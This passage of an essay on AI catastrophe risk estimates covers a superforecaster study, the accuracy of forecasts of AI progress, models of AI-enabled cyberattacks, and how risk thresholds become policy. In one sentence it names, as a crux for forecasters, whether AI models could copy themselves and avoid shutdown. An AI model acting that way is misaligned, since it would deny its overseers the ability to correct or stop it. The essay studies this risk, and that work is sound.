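| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence was not all due to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The study also used a narrower definition of catastrophe than Carlsmith's, counting only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

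Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the gap. Disagreement about the next few years did not explain most of it either. The researchers looked for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates. For example, a participant who gave an estimate of 25 per cent might lower it to 6.2 per cent after a reassuring answer or raise it to 29.7 per cent after a worrying one. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

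The groups differed much more about the long run, although both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

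The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, referred some of the concerned group. The medians therefore don't measure how common each view is. The study is better evidence that informed people can understand each other's arguments and still differ by a factor of more than 100 in their probability estimates.

### What past forecasts of AI progress show

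Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of catastrophe, can already be checked against outcomes. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which its AI agents had found.

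This most directly affects Carlsmith's first premise. But setting that premise's probability to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged raises the total only from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. Faster progress could have a larger effect through the third premise, because Carlsmith counted 50 years of safety research as a reason for hope.

It is also a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, and the sceptics' date of 2450 looks less credible. But a wrong forecast about mathematics does not mean they are wrong about whether governments would contain a dangerous system. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so AI's abilities can grow much faster than its effects on society.

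Better forecasting tools may eventually help. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts matter here because five of Carlsmith's six premises are conditional.

### Models of smaller disasters

Recent quantitative models mostly address narrower dangers, for which some data exist. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware. For each kind, they estimated the yearly damage:

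damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

The probability of success is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack. If 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the expected damage rises to about $51 million a year.

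Murray and colleagues began with estimates of attacks without AI, drawn from threat reports and past cases, so their model has a stronger empirical basis than Carlsmith's. They still relied on judgement to estimate the effect of AI. Nine human experts estimated it for one scenario, and a language model playing five different experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios. In the scenario that both assessed, the humans predicted a much larger increase in total damage than the language model did, in places more than ten times as large. Estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

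Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be correlated, and that most current models assume none are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that a recent, well-publicised failure can bias expert estimates, leading experts to overrate similar events and neglect common but less memorable ones.

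Some researchers therefore want less precise outputs. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses bands of risk rather than single figures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) instead maps who or what controls a system and looks for ways that control could become unsafe. Such a map can reveal a missing safeguard without any probabilities, but it cannot show whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept.

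### From a probability to a policy

Policymakers also need a measure of severity, and for an existential catastrophe the choice of measure can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a safety programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people and their lives count too, it saves 10 billion. Even Thorstad's probability of 1 in 5 million would then mean 2 billion lost lives in expectation. Risk aversion has a much smaller effect, since Buchak's example of a cautious attitude only roughly doubles the weight given to such a rare loss.

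If risk is calculated as probability times severity, almost any scenario with enough victims outweighs every ordinary danger, however weak the evidence for it. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But a thousand separate dangers of one in two million each add up to about 1 in 2,000, so whether they fall below the cutoff depends on whether the analyst counts them separately or together. Another remedy is to cap severity, but then a loss twice as large as the cap counts no more than a loss at the cap. It is also reasonable to distrust any tiny estimate, because nobody can tell one in a trillion from one in ten trillion by judgement alone.

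The dispute about AI mostly does not depend on such tiny probabilities. The sceptics' median of 0.12 per cent is more than 1 in 1,000, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. That is plausible for precautions that sacrifice little, but less so for halting AI development, where the benefits lost could be large and the exact probability would matter a great deal. The *reduction* in risk from any single measure may also be tiny, in which case the problem of tiny probabilities returns.

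The sceptics' 0.12 per cent, spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, is about 1 in 64,000 a year. Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, spread from 2021 to 2070, is about 1 in 950 a year. Rasmussen's team put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion. Regulators who applied a similar standard to AI would consider even the sceptics' figure too high, but no formula shows that they should apply it.

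Lawmakers have not settled on a tolerable level of risk either. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. AI companies set their own thresholds, mostly for what a model can do, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Companies profit from loose limits, which is a good reason for a public body to set the limits instead.

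Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness in debates about whether an AI system is safe. The vagueness may arise because nobody has yet found the exact boundary, because different groups mean different things by "safe", or because the options are too different to rank. More measurement helps only in the first case. Dobbe and his colleagues want developers to deliberate with the people a system affects and to keep channels open for their feedback. This approach suits harms that people survive and can report, but the public would have to set the limit for an irreversible catastrophe in advance, using estimates as uncertain as Carlsmith's.
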